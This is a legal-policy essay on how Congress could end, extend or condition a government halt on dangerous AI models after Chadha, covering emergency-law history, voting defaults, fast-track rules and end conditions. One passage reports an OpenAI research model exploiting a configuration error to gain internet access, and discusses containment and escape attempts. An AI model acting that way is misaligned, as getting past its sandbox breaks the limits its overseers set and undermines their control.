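The act does not define an emergency, and Pildes (2019) argues in *The Supreme Court's Contribution to the Confrontation Over Emergency Powers* that the veto explains why. A definition written in advance might miss a new kind of crisis, and Congress could leave the word undefined because it expected to decide afterwards whether the President had applied it properly. IEEPA, the 1977 emergency law at issue in *Learning Resources*, originally had a similar veto clause that let both houses stop the President from using its powers.

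After *Chadha*, Congress could no longer end a national emergency by concurrent resolution, but the President could still declare one under the National Emergencies Act, which does not define the term. In 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. A simple majority can therefore end an emergency only if the President does not veto the resolution, and a President who wants the emergency to end can end it without Congress.

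The six-month reviews and the annual lapse have not made up for the loss of the legislative veto. Congress ignored the reviews for decades, and a federal appeals court held in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987) that an emergency continues even if Congress never holds them. The annual lapse rarely ends an emergency because Presidents routinely renew.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026, and its notes show at least 47 still in force on that date. The status of several others is unclear, including one for the 2009 swine flu pandemic that no President appears to have formally ended or renewed. President Trump declared another emergency, over the security of the power grid, on August 26, which would bring the number in force to at least 48. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*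 also counts 48.

The oldest national emergency still in effect is now 47 years old. President Carter declared it over the Iranian hostage crisis in November 1979, and every President since has renewed it. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extends it to November 2027 on the grounds that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. In September Trump also renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with the explanation that "the terrorist threat continues" (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

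Notices like these would not satisfy the FRONTIER Act's renewal rules, but the history of the emergencies law still warns against a loose trigger. Congress left "emergency" undefined partly because it trusted a check that it later lost in Chadha. A halt statute should have a trigger that Congress could accept even if it never managed to overrule the Secretary.

### The votes since 2019

Congress rarely tested the amended law until President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border in February 2019 to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The table shows the main votes to end emergencies since then.

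| Emergency | House | Senate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican border, first resolution (2019) | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the House fell 38 votes short of an override |
| Mexican border, second resolution (2019) | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the Senate fell 7 votes short of an override |
| COVID-19 (2023) | 229–197 | 68–23 | President Biden signed it |
| Tariffs on Brazil (2025) | No vote in 2025 | 52–48 | The tariffs continued |
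| Tariffs on most countries (2025) | No vote in 2025 | 49–49 in April, 51–47 in October | The tariffs continued |
| Tariffs on Canada (2025 and 2026) | 219–211 in February 2026 | 51–48 in April 2025, 50–46 in October 2025 | The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs nine days after the House vote |

Under the 1976 rules, Congress's first resolution against the border emergency would have ended it in March 2019. The emergency instead lasted until President Biden took office in January 2021, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back in office in 2025.

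House leaders used a rule change to block votes on the tariff emergencies until February 2026. When the House finally voted on the Canada emergency, 219 members supported ending it. That would have been enough for the House's half of a concurrent resolution, but overriding a veto would have taken 287 votes at the same turnout. *Learning Resources* soon made the question much less urgent. Even so, according to the Brennan Center, Trump renewed the underlying trade-deficit emergency in March 2026, a month after the ruling.

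The COVID-19 resolution is the only case on the Brennan Center's list in which Congress ended an emergency. It was an easy case because Biden had already announced that he would let the emergency end on May 11, 2023, and Congress ended it only a month earlier.

These votes do not prove that Congress would have used a legislative veto in the same way. Some senators may have voted against the border emergency or the tariffs because they expected a presidential veto to protect the policy, so they could show disapproval without being responsible for the result. Other members may have stayed loyal to the President because a vote against him would have lost anyway and only caused them trouble. The two effects push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

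### How much the ruling mattered

Scholars disagree about how much power Congress lost in 1983. Pildes suggests that *Chadha* may be the Supreme Court's most consequential decision on the balance between Congress and the President. He also argues that it pushed the courts into a role Congress had meant to keep for itself, since opponents of an emergency declaration who cannot win a vote in Congress will sue instead. He made this prediction during the border dispute, and the tariff case seven years later fits it well.

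Others think Congress found ways around the ruling. According to one survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, Congress enacted nearly 1,000 more legislative vetoes between the decision and the end of 2013. Courts would not enforce them, but officials often obey anyway. For example, a spending law might require an agency to get the appropriations committees' approval before moving money between programs. The agency could legally ignore this requirement, but it has reason to comply because the same committees will write its budget the next year.

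That kind of influence probably works best on matters the President doesn't care about. A committee might persuade Commerce to narrow a halt on a little-known developer, which the Secretary could lawfully do by rescinding part of the order. It would be much less likely to end a halt that the White House had publicly defended. A committee chair whose district depends on an AI company could also misuse this influence by quietly threatening Commerce's budget until it lifted a justified halt, and the public might never learn why.

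The tariff dispute has revived interest in the formal legislative veto. In *Learning Resources*, Justice Gorsuch wrote that "retrieving a lost power is no easy business in our constitutional order," because any President who values a power will veto a bill to take it away. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!*, an essay published soon after the ruling, agrees with him about the problem and proposes the legislative veto as part of the solution. It mentions a 1990s book by Jessica Korn, which argued that Congress had kept control of policy without the veto. In the essay's view, that conclusion has held up poorly because Congress has become so partisan that a President's own party will nearly always block an override.

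The essay also points out that the Speaker of the House can now refuse to hold a vote on the grounds that the President would veto the result. A legislative veto would remove that excuse, and the public could blame Congress for leaving a policy in place. But the essay concedes that a Congress unwilling to confront the President would rarely use the legislative veto.

Experience with the emergencies law suggests that both camps are partly right. A working veto might well have changed the outcome of the 2019 border emergency, and perhaps of the dispute over the Canadian tariffs. It would probably have made no difference to most of the emergencies now in force, because they mainly support economic sanctions that Congress has shown little interest in ending. *Chadha* matters most when a majority in both houses strongly opposes something the President wants to keep. A long and controversial AI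 halt could easily lead to that kind of dispute.

Reviving the legislative veto would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court decision overruling *Chadha*. The current Court seems unlikely to overrule it, having just strengthened the President's control of federal agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so a halt statute has to work without a legislative veto.

### Congress cannot prolong a halt either

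Most complaints about *Chadha* come from people who want Congress to restrain the President. But supporters of AI safety might worry more that a Secretary will lift a halt too early, perhaps after lobbying by the developer. They might want a clause that keeps the order in force if either house objects to rescinding it.

A clause letting the House restore a halt that the Secretary had rescinded would be even closer to the one in *Chadha* than a veto over the halt itself. The Attorney General had lifted a burden from Chadha, and the House voted to put it back. A House vote to restore the order against Tern would do the same to Halden. Congress could put Tern back under a halt only by passing a law, which a President who supported the Secretary could veto.

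Congress also cannot extend an expiring order by concurrent resolution. If the Secretary lets Tern's order lapse on July 9, 2030, a concurrent resolution that both houses passed unanimously on July 8 would not keep the model switched off.

The wording of an invalid clause can decide what remains after a court removes it. Compare two ways of giving Congress a say over renewal:

- "The order ends after 90 days unless both houses extend it by concurrent resolution." Without the invalid part, the order ends after 90 days, and nobody can extend it except by passing a new law.
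- "The Secretary may renew the order every 90 days unless both houses object by concurrent resolution." Without the invalid part, the Secretary may renew the order every 90 days for as long as the statute's other conditions allow.

After a successful lawsuit, the first sentence would force the government to release a model that might still be dangerous, and the second would leave renewal entirely to the Secretary and the courts, even though both seem to give Congress the final word.

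## Votes that comply with Chadha and what happens when Congress does nothing

Under *Chadha*, Congress cannot end a halt without the President, but it can decide in advance what happens if it passes nothing. A statute can let a halt order continue until a joint resolution of disapproval ends it, or end the order unless a joint resolution of approval extends it. Either resolution goes to the President and becomes a law. If Congress fails to finish in time, as it usually does, the halt continues under the first rule and ends under the second.

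Neither House bill on AI gives Congress a special vote. Under the FRONTIER Act, committees would receive copies of orders. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, requires a report to Congress after each order but sets no deadline for the report. Members who objected to an order could introduce an ordinary bill to end it, but a committee could ignore the bill and 41 senators could prevent a final vote.

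### The votes each rule requires

The table assumes that every seat is filled, every member votes and Senate rules allow a decision by simple majority.

| Rule in the statute | If the President wants the halt | If the President opposes the halt |
|---|---|---|
| The order continues unless Congress disapproves it | It ends only if 290 representatives and 67 senators override a veto | The Secretary can rescind it without Congress |
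| The order ends unless Congress approves it | It continues only if 218 representatives and 51 senators vote for it | It continues only if 290 representatives and 67 senators override a veto, and the Secretary can still rescind it |
| The Secretary must notify Congress and wait before renewing | The renewal takes effect after the wait unless 290 representatives and 67 senators block it | The Secretary does not renew, and the order lapses |
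| The order has a fixed limit that only a new law can extend | It continues only if 218 representatives and 51 senators pass the law | It continues only if 290 representatives and 67 senators pass the law over a veto |

Under a disapproval rule, 34 senators can keep a halt going even if the other 66 and all 435 representatives want to end it. An approval rule lets 218 representatives end a halt that the President and the entire Senate support. The halt also ends without a vote if the Speaker never schedules the resolution.

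The President's opposition is hard to overcome under any of these rules. Even if Congress overrides a veto to approve an order, the Secretary of Commerce can rescind it the next day under White House pressure. To keep the halt in place, Congress would have to write the halt itself into the new law and remove the Secretary's power to lift it.

Disapproval resolutions sometimes become law even though the President can veto them. The Congressional Research Service notes that a President may sign one that overturns an action by a predecessor or by a body the White House does not control. Congress has used the Congressional Review Act, which provides a quick vote on new regulations, to cancel a previous administration's rules. Disapproval would be less useful against a halt. A new President usually needs months to repeal a regulation but could have a halt order rescinded in a day, and after *Trump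 v. Slaughter* few agencies with power over companies are outside the President's control. Disapproval would matter mainly when a President privately wanted to abandon a halt but preferred that Congress take responsibility.

### Notice before a renewal

A report-and-wait clause requires an official to notify Congress and then wait a fixed time before acting. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement for court rules of procedure in *Sibbach v. Wilson & Co.* (1941), and *Chadha* mentions such clauses with approval. Congress can set the waiting period in calendar days or count only days when it is in session.

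A wait before the first halt order would be a mistake, because the dangerous model could keep running while Congress reviewed the notice. The usual solution is a temporary power that applies during the wait. For example, when a President asks Congress to cancel spending, the Impoundment Control Act lets the President withhold the money while Congress considers the request. A provisional halt order could similarly cover the wait, but under the FRONTIER Act a slow hearing can use up nearly all of the order's 45 days.

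A waiting period works better for renewals. In the original example, the final order against Tern, the invented model, ran until July 9, 2030. If the Secretary made a new finding during the last three weeks, as proposed earlier, Congress could receive it by June 24 and have 15 days to review it. That is too little time to pass a law over a veto, but committees could question the Secretary while the decision was still open, and a Secretary who expected those questions would have reason to prepare a better finding.

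### Waiting periods that Congress can lengthen

Some laws let Congress extend a waiting period by vote. Under the Russia Sanctions Review Act of 2017, the President must notify Congress before easing certain sanctions and normally wait 30 days. If both houses pass a joint resolution against the change, the wait continues while the President decides whether to sign it. If the President vetoes the resolution, the wait continues again so that Congress can try to override the veto.

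No court has settled whether this is constitutional. An opponent would argue that both houses have changed someone's legal position with a vote the President did not sign, which *Chadha* forbids. Defenders would reply that the extra time is short and exists only to let normal lawmaking finish. They can also cite a federal appeals court's warning against reading *Chadha* too literally, since a congressional subpoena imposes a legal duty on a private person without a new law. Opponents can cite *Hechinger*, the second airport case, where the court objected to a delay that began only if a board under Congress's control chose to start it.

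If a vote of both houses could lengthen the wait before the Secretary lifted a halt, Tern's developer, Halden, might sue over every extra day its model stayed off. Congress could avoid this risk by fixing a single waiting period long enough for a vote, the President's ten days (not counting Sundays) to consider the resolution, and an override attempt. A vote alone would then not change the length of the wait or anyone's duties. Congress could still shorten the wait by passing a law that approved the Secretary's decision early.

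### The dispute over approval rules

Most of the legal argument about approval rules comes from debate over the Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act, a bill unrelated to emergencies that Rep. Geoff Davis, a Kentucky Republican, introduced in October 2009. Under the bill, a major regulation could take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The bill has passed the House more than once but has never become law, so no court has ruled on it.

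Defenders of the REINS Act point out that the approval resolution passes both houses and goes to the President, as *Chadha* requires. According to Brookings' *Losing hold of the REINS*, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge and later a Supreme Court justice, reached the same conclusion about approval systems soon after *Chadha*. Some supporters add that the Act would leave agencies with only the power to propose major rules, so a house that ignored a proposal would not be vetoing anything.

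Opponents reply that one house could kill a finished regulation by refusing to vote on it, which amounts to a one-house veto. The Congressional Research Service describes a further argument from the law professor Ronald Levin. Under the REINS Act, a major rule would still go through the same procedures as any other rule, including public comment and possible review in court, so it is hard to call the result a mere proposal when only the vote in Congress distinguishes it from an ordinary regulation. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Why the REINS Act Is Unconstitutional* also objects specifically to the approval requirement for major rules.

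The defenders seem to have the better argument, because Congress could refuse to delegate the power at all. But the opponents' point has some force where a statute first grants a complete power and then lets one house's silence cancel its use. A drafter can largely avoid the problem through wording. Compare these two clauses:

- "The Secretary may halt a model for as long as it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order ends if Congress has not approved it within 135 days."
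- "The Secretary may halt a model for up to 135 days. Only a law enacted after the order begins can provide for a longer halt."

The first clause gives the Secretary an open-ended power that ends if Congress does not act. The second clause never gives the Secretary power beyond day 135, so Congress takes nothing away by not acting. The 150-day limit on the 2026 import surcharge works the same way. The second clause also leaves less for a court to remove. If a court struck the approval sentence from the first clause, the Secretary could be left with a halt power that had no time limit.

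### Fast-track votes and the days that did not count

An approval rule needs a guaranteed vote, or a committee chair could end a halt by holding back the resolution. Fast-track procedures are meant to provide that vote. A typical statute prescribes the resolution's wording, removes the resolution from a committee that delays, limits debate and amendments, and prevents a Senate filibuster. Under the National Emergencies Act, a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency, and a floor vote must follow within three days.

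Fast-track procedures have a weakness, because the Constitution lets each house set its own rules. Most fast-track laws state this explicitly, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* notes that the House can change such procedures even though it enacted them in a statute.

House leaders used this freedom in March 2025 to protect President Trump's tariffs. Democrats wanted votes on ending three emergencies that he had declared on February 1 to justify tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. As Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explained, Republicans added a sentence to the rule for debating a government spending bill. It provided that no remaining day of that year's session would "constitute a calendar day" under the emergencies law, so the 15-day deadline never arrived.

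The House adopted the rule on March 11, 216 to 214, according to the tracking site LegiPlex. A Republican who objected to the sentence would have had to vote against bringing the spending bill to the floor. In April, Rep. Tim Kennedy, a New York Democrat, proposed *Amending House Resolution 211* (2025) to restore the missing days, but his resolution went to the Rules Committee, which had written the original rule.

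House leaders then repeated the maneuver. The National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* quotes another rule that stopped the count from April 9 through September 30, 2025. Reason reported that in September the House suspended the count until March 31, 2026, for an emergency declared on July 30. The Senate had passed resolutions that the House was supposed to vote on within 18 days. In a letter to the Speaker published by Sen. Kaine's office, senators complained that the House had stretched a single calendar day from March to the following January.

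The tactic failed only when the Speaker no longer had a majority for it. On February 10, 2026, he tried to extend the ban through July 31 in a rule for unrelated bills, but the House rejected the rule 217 to 214, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House voted against the Canada emergency the next day.

Congress can make it harder for a majority to set aside a halt statute's fast-track rules, but cannot prevent it. The statute might require a separate recorded vote on any change to those rules, but a majority could waive that requirement too. The Senate might protect a guaranteed vote better than the House, because Senate rules are normally harder to change.

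The expiry date is more secure than the guaranteed vote because it is a matter of law rather than procedure. If the House declared that July did not count, a halt order due to end on July 17 would still end that day. Leaders who block the vote keep the halt in place under a disapproval rule and end it under an approval rule, so Congress should choose a default it could accept if the guaranteed vote never happened.

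### Which default suits an AI halt

The choice matters more here than in most emergencies because both mistakes can be hard to undo. If a halt lapses by accident, the developer could publish the model's weights that afternoon, and no later vote would recover the copies, whereas the government can restore a lapsed tariff after losing some revenue. A needless halt also does more damage than most needless emergencies, because a model that waits a year for Congress may be obsolete by the time the halt ends, while an old sanctions program may continue for years with little effect on most Americans.

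The best argument for ending a halt unless Congress approves it is that this puts the burden on the people with the most information and power. A President who wants a halt can release evidence, help draft the resolution and lobby members of the same party. If the real purpose is to punish a company, the President needs majorities in both houses to support the halt publicly. The dozens of national emergencies still in force show how rarely Congress ends something that continues by default.

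The best argument for letting a halt continue when Congress does nothing is that Congress can miss a deadline for reasons unrelated to AI. In the fall of 2025, the House held no votes for almost eight weeks during a dispute over government funding. A 30-day approval period could have fit within that break. If inaction ended the halt, a developer would also need to influence only the leaders of one house to block the approval vote, and no member would have to cast a recorded vote to release a dangerous model.

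A rough calculation shows how these arguments compare. Suppose 100 halts reach their deadline with the President's support, and 50 are still needed. If each house has an independent 80 percent chance of approving a needed halt in time, both do so 64 percent of the time, so 32 needed halts continue and 18 end too early. Assume Congress never approves an unneeded halt, and under a disapproval rule overrides the President on only two of the 50 unneeded ones. The table adds a third option, in which a judge ends 35 unneeded halts and, by mistake, five needed ones.

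| Rule | Needed halts that end | Unneeded halts that continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ends unless Congress approves | 18 | 0 |
| Continues unless Congress disapproves | 0 | 48 |
| Continues only if a judge agrees | 5 | 15 |

Compared with disapproval, the approval rule prevents 48 needless extensions but causes 18 more dangerous releases. It is better only if a dangerous release is less than about 2.7 times as harmful as a needless extension (48 ÷ 18). Compared with the judge, it prevents 15 needless extensions but causes 13 more dangerous releases, so it is better only if a dangerous release is less than about 1.2 times as harmful as a needless extension.

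These figures are invented, and the result would change if Congress were more reliable or the judge more timid. But the comparison supports the earlier proposal that a judge should decide whether a halt on a named developer continues after a year. A judge can examine the evidence about one model, and the decision doesn't depend on the congressional calendar.

A vote in Congress on one company's model would also invite a lawsuit under the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person without a trial. Congress would probably win if the law was clearly protective. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a law barring federal agencies from using a Russian company's software, because Congress was protecting government networks rather than punishing the company. But a long halt of a company's main product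 would burden it much more than losing the federal government as a customer.

For a halt on the whole industry, by contrast, the better default is that the order ends unless a new law extends it. Whether the country should give up months of AI progress is more a political decision than a factual one, so elected majorities should make it.

### Adapting the 30-day reform

Proposals to reform the National Emergencies Act offer a model for such a vote. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a Senate bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The idea has drawn support from both parties. In the last Congress, a House committee backed a version by unanimous voice vote and a Senate committee backed one by 13 to 1, according to a letter from advocacy groups published by the Niskanen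 Center. Reps. Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, reintroduced the House bill on August 20, 2026 (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval*, 2026).

Under the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), the House version, an approved emergency would last a year, and each further year would need another law. Committees would have ten days to act on a resolution before losing control of it. If Congress did not approve an emergency, the President could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of that presidential term.

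The bill excludes emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, so it would not have applied to the 2025 tariff emergencies and would not affect most sanctions programs. The Brennan Center supports the 30-day rule but wants Congress to reform IEEPA separately, because it thinks an approval vote alone is unlikely to solve the problems with sanctions.

Several parts of the bill would suit a general AI halt. The bill would let Congress approve some of the powers the President listed and reject others, so a resolution on AI might continue a ban on training while allowing existing models back into use. The bill also provides that approval does not expand the President's legal authority. A similar clause in a halt statute would let a developer keep arguing in court that the original order was unlawful.

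Members of Congress can judge within thirty days whether a hurricane is an emergency, but they would need longer to examine technical evidence about AI. If a general halt followed the FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, Congress could use the 90 days to hold hearings and vote. It would still have about eight weeks if that period included a five-week August recess.

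The ARTICLE ONE Act delays its deadline only if Congress is "physically unable to convene" because of an attack or another emergency, so a budget dispute would not delay it. The *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) instead uses 20 session or legislative days, so days when members are away would not count. Under that method, leaders who favored a halt could prolong it by keeping their house out of session. A halt statute should count calendar days and set a period long enough to outlast an ordinary recess.

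The ban on a second declaration is also too strict for AI. If a general halt expired because of an unrelated political fight, the President could not order another on the same facts for as long as three or four years. The law could instead allow one 30-day reissue after any lapse, whatever the reason. Allowing a reissue if Congress ran out of time but forbidding one if either house voted no would make the President's power depend on the vote of a single house, which brings back the *Chadha* problem.

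An accidental lapse would do less harm if the government could still act against individual developers. The statute should state that the end of a general halt does not prevent the Secretary from halting a particular model on evidence about that model. In the days before a deadline, officials could prepare provisional orders for the few systems they considered most dangerous.

### If a court strikes the check

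Members who vote for a halt power because it has an approval rule will want to know whether the power survives if a court strikes down the rule. Courts usually remove the invalid clause and keep the power, but the Congressional Research Service cites an exception, *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987). The law in that case let the President delay spending unless Congress objected through a legislative veto. The federal appeals court in Washington decided that Congress would not have granted the power without the veto, so both were invalid. The Supreme Court set out its present test in *Alaska Airlines* shortly afterwards, but the earlier case still matters to drafters because appeals over halt orders under the FRONTIER Act would go to the same appeals court.

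Congress can specify in the statute whether the halt power survives if a court strikes down the approval rule. As with a legislative veto, an inseverability clause would give every halted developer a reason to challenge the rule, because the halt power would fall with it. Ordinary severability would instead give the Secretary a reason to challenge the rule, because the Secretary could escape a time limit if a court found the rule unconstitutional.

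A narrower clause avoids both problems. When Congress created the airport review board described earlier, it provided that if a court order stopped the board from working, the airports authority could not take any action that required the board's review. Those actions were the major decisions that Congress wanted to supervise, so routine business could continue.

A halt statute could use the same approach. If a court struck down the approval rule, every general halt order would end on day 135 or 30 days after the ruling, whichever is later. The Secretary would keep the power to issue orders up to that limit, along with the separate power over named developers. The government would gain at most a few weeks by defeating the approval rule, and a developer could not eliminate the halt power by challenging the rule. Congress would have at least 30 days to pass a replacement before a halt already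 in force ended.

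## The conditions for ending a halt

An expiry date ends a halt whether or not the danger has passed. A statute can also end a halt on a condition, such as the developer having repaired its model. A condition fits the purpose of a halt better than a date, but people can disagree about whether the developer has met it. The statute therefore has to settle who decides, and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

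The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses both methods. The Secretary of Commerce can renew an order only by finding that the danger still exists, so doubt at a renewal helps the developer. If the developer applies for rescission between renewals, the bill does not specify who must prove what. In May the Secretary could therefore refuse to release Tern, the invented model from earlier examples, because its developer, Halden, had not proved it safe. In July, on the same evidence, the Secretary might be unable to renew the order because nobody could prove Tern dangerous.

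Suppose 100 developers each ask to restart one model. Tests show that 30 of the models are safe and 20 are dangerous. The tests are inconclusive for the other 50, five of which are in fact dangerous. If the government must prove danger, 80 models restart, including the five dangerous ones. If developers must prove safety, only 30 restart and 45 harmless models stay off. The second rule is better only if releasing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as keeping a harmless one off.

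For very short stops, OpenAI places the burden of proof on showing that training can safely continue. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff must pause a training run if the company's monitoring tools raise an alert that they cannot show to be false within 30 minutes. This burden makes sense when a pause means losing a few hours of computing, but it is harder to justify when a company has been unable to sell its main product for a year.

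Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, and a halt statute could assign them to different parties. Halden would have to supply the test results, the records and access to the model, because nobody else has them. The Secretary would then have to show that the danger was still more likely than not to meet the statutory trigger. In an industry-wide halt, the statute could reasonably require a developer that wants an exemption to prove its case, since the government cannot examine every model at once.

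### Five ways to define the end

| The halt ends when | Who can bring that about | How the condition can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer corrects a defect | The developer | The repair hides the fault, or the model has another one |
| An official accepts a safety case | The developer and the official | The official demands certainty, or approves a weak argument |
| New rules are in force | An agency or Congress | The rules never arrive, or they are too weak |
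| Inspectors can verify compliance abroad | Foreign governments | One government refuses and prolongs the halt |
| Another state breaks its promise | Any state the clause covers | The halt ends just as the danger grows |

The obvious condition for ending a halt on a single model is that the defect has been corrected, but investigators often find other faults while examining the first. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. That June, FAA pilots testing in a simulator found a separate problem with the plane's flight computer. The agency lifted the grounding in November 2020 and required new software, wiring changes and pilot training.

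Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must rescind an order once the developer meets the criteria stated in it. If Halden repaired the fault listed in March but testers found another in May, the Secretary would have to lift the order despite the second fault and start again with a new provisional one. Every order should therefore include the criterion that testing has revealed no other danger serious enough to justify a halt.

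A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one for each offshore oil installation after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Because the operator has to consider everything that could go wrong, a safety case can cover dangers that the original order did not mention. But nobody has an agreed method for showing that an AI model is not concealing something. An official who insisted on that proof might never accept a safety case, so the statute should tie the required evidence to the proposed use, with much less required for running Tern on an isolated network than for selling it to the public.

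Verification abroad is a suitable condition for ending a halt meant to buy time for an international agreement. Once inspectors can confirm that no country is exceeding the agreed limits, development can resume within them. But a rival could prolong an American halt by refusing inspections, so the halt also needs an end date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

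### Restarting in stages

A halt doesn't have to end all at once. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model only for particular users, purposes or channels of access, or forbid running it without specified safeguards. The Secretary can also rescind part of an order. For Tern, the stages might be:

1. Testers use it on a network with no outside connection.
2. Halden's staff use it to write code, still without an outside connection.
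3. Staff use it on live networks, with an outside auditor reading the logs.
4. The order ends.

The best reason to lift a halt in stages is that a switched-off model produces little new evidence. Each stage lets officials see how Tern behaves under slightly riskier conditions while they can still stop it. Irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights, should come last.

Staged release also has a drawback for the developer. A government that controls which customers a company can serve can use that control to bargain for other things, as Commerce could with Anthropic in June 2026. Each stage should have its own written criteria and decision deadline.

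### What OpenAI treated as enough to restart

OpenAI paused its own work twice in 2026. The first pause was a two-week stop to some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

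OpenAI's restart in August was gradual. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many computing jobs stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments, starting with safety and alignment work. A statute could copy that order of priority, because a halt that also stops the research needed to end it will last longer than necessary.

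The August upgrades did not prevent one of OpenAI's research models from using a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1. When it announced the restart on October 23, it said it had tightened its security controls and barred internet access for frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported.

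Cutting off internet access is useful as a legal condition because it changes the model's surroundings, and an inspector can check whether a computer is connected. It is much harder to check whether a model would still try to escape if it could. Isolation is a condition only for restarting training, and a product that customers reach over the internet needs other safeguards.

OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, well within a 45-day provisional order, so a short halt can be long enough to repair containment. It came about a month after OpenAI announced the first pause. OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. Under a halt statute, someone outside the company should test the repairs, and a second failure of the same kind should lead to a longer observation period before the next restart.

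### The pause on gain-of-function research

The federal government has already run a halt that ended only when new rules appeared. On October 17, 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily among mammals through the air. The White House also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

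The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, which took 38 months. A federal advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, and allowed each department to lift its own pause once it had a suitable review process. The Department of Health and Human Services took another 11 months to produce one, on December 19, 2017. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, lifted the pause the same day.

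The delay was easier to tolerate because agencies could exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH eventually exempted 10 of the 21 projects that the pause had stopped. Without these exemptions, officials might have faced more pressure to finish the policy, but they would also have held up work on MERS during an active outbreak.

The condition was easy to check, since anyone could see whether the department had published a policy, but it did not require the policy to be good. In 2018 the department approved two influenza projects under the new process without announcing the approvals. When they became public the next year, scientists complained that they could not see who had reviewed the projects or why they had passed. A halt statute that ends when rules take effect should specify what the rules must contain, including a requirement to publish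 the reasons for each approval.

A second pause began on May 5, 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House had replaced the existing policy. The order gave officials 120 days, until September 2, to replace it. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, but officials missed the deadline. They also missed a related deadline in early August for revised rules on screening orders of synthetic DNA.

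The suspension continued after officials missed the September deadline, so the laboratories bore the consequences of the officials' delay. An AI halt that waits for new rules should have a fallback. If the agency has not finished by a set date, developers could apply individually to restart under temporary standards written into the statute. The agency would then have a reason to finish, since reviewing individual applications is slower than applying a general rule, and missing the deadline would not by itself release every model.

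### The Sanders bill

On September 23, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed an AI pause with a similar end condition. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on less powerful but still advanced systems, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

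Sanders and Casar's bill would start a pause immediately, without a trigger, so it is a moratorium rather than a dormant halt statute. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the proposal, adds that the regulator must have processes for reviewing models. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

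"Fully staffed" is a poor condition for ending a halt because so many people could prevent it. The Senate could refuse to confirm a secretary, or Congress could withhold the money to hire anyone. Something like this happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010. The bureau could not use some of its powers until it had a director, and in May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would not confirm one unless Congress restructured the bureau. President Obama installed a director without a Senate vote in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm that director until July 2013. Senators who wanted an AI halt to continue could use the same tactic.

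The condition could also allow a President who disliked the pause to end it too early, by appointing a small staff, publishing a few pages of permissive rules and declaring the condition met. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, so this is a realistic possibility if Congress overrode his veto. The sponsors could reduce both risks by dropping the staffing requirement, listing the minimum contents of the rules and letting a court decide whether the department had covered them.

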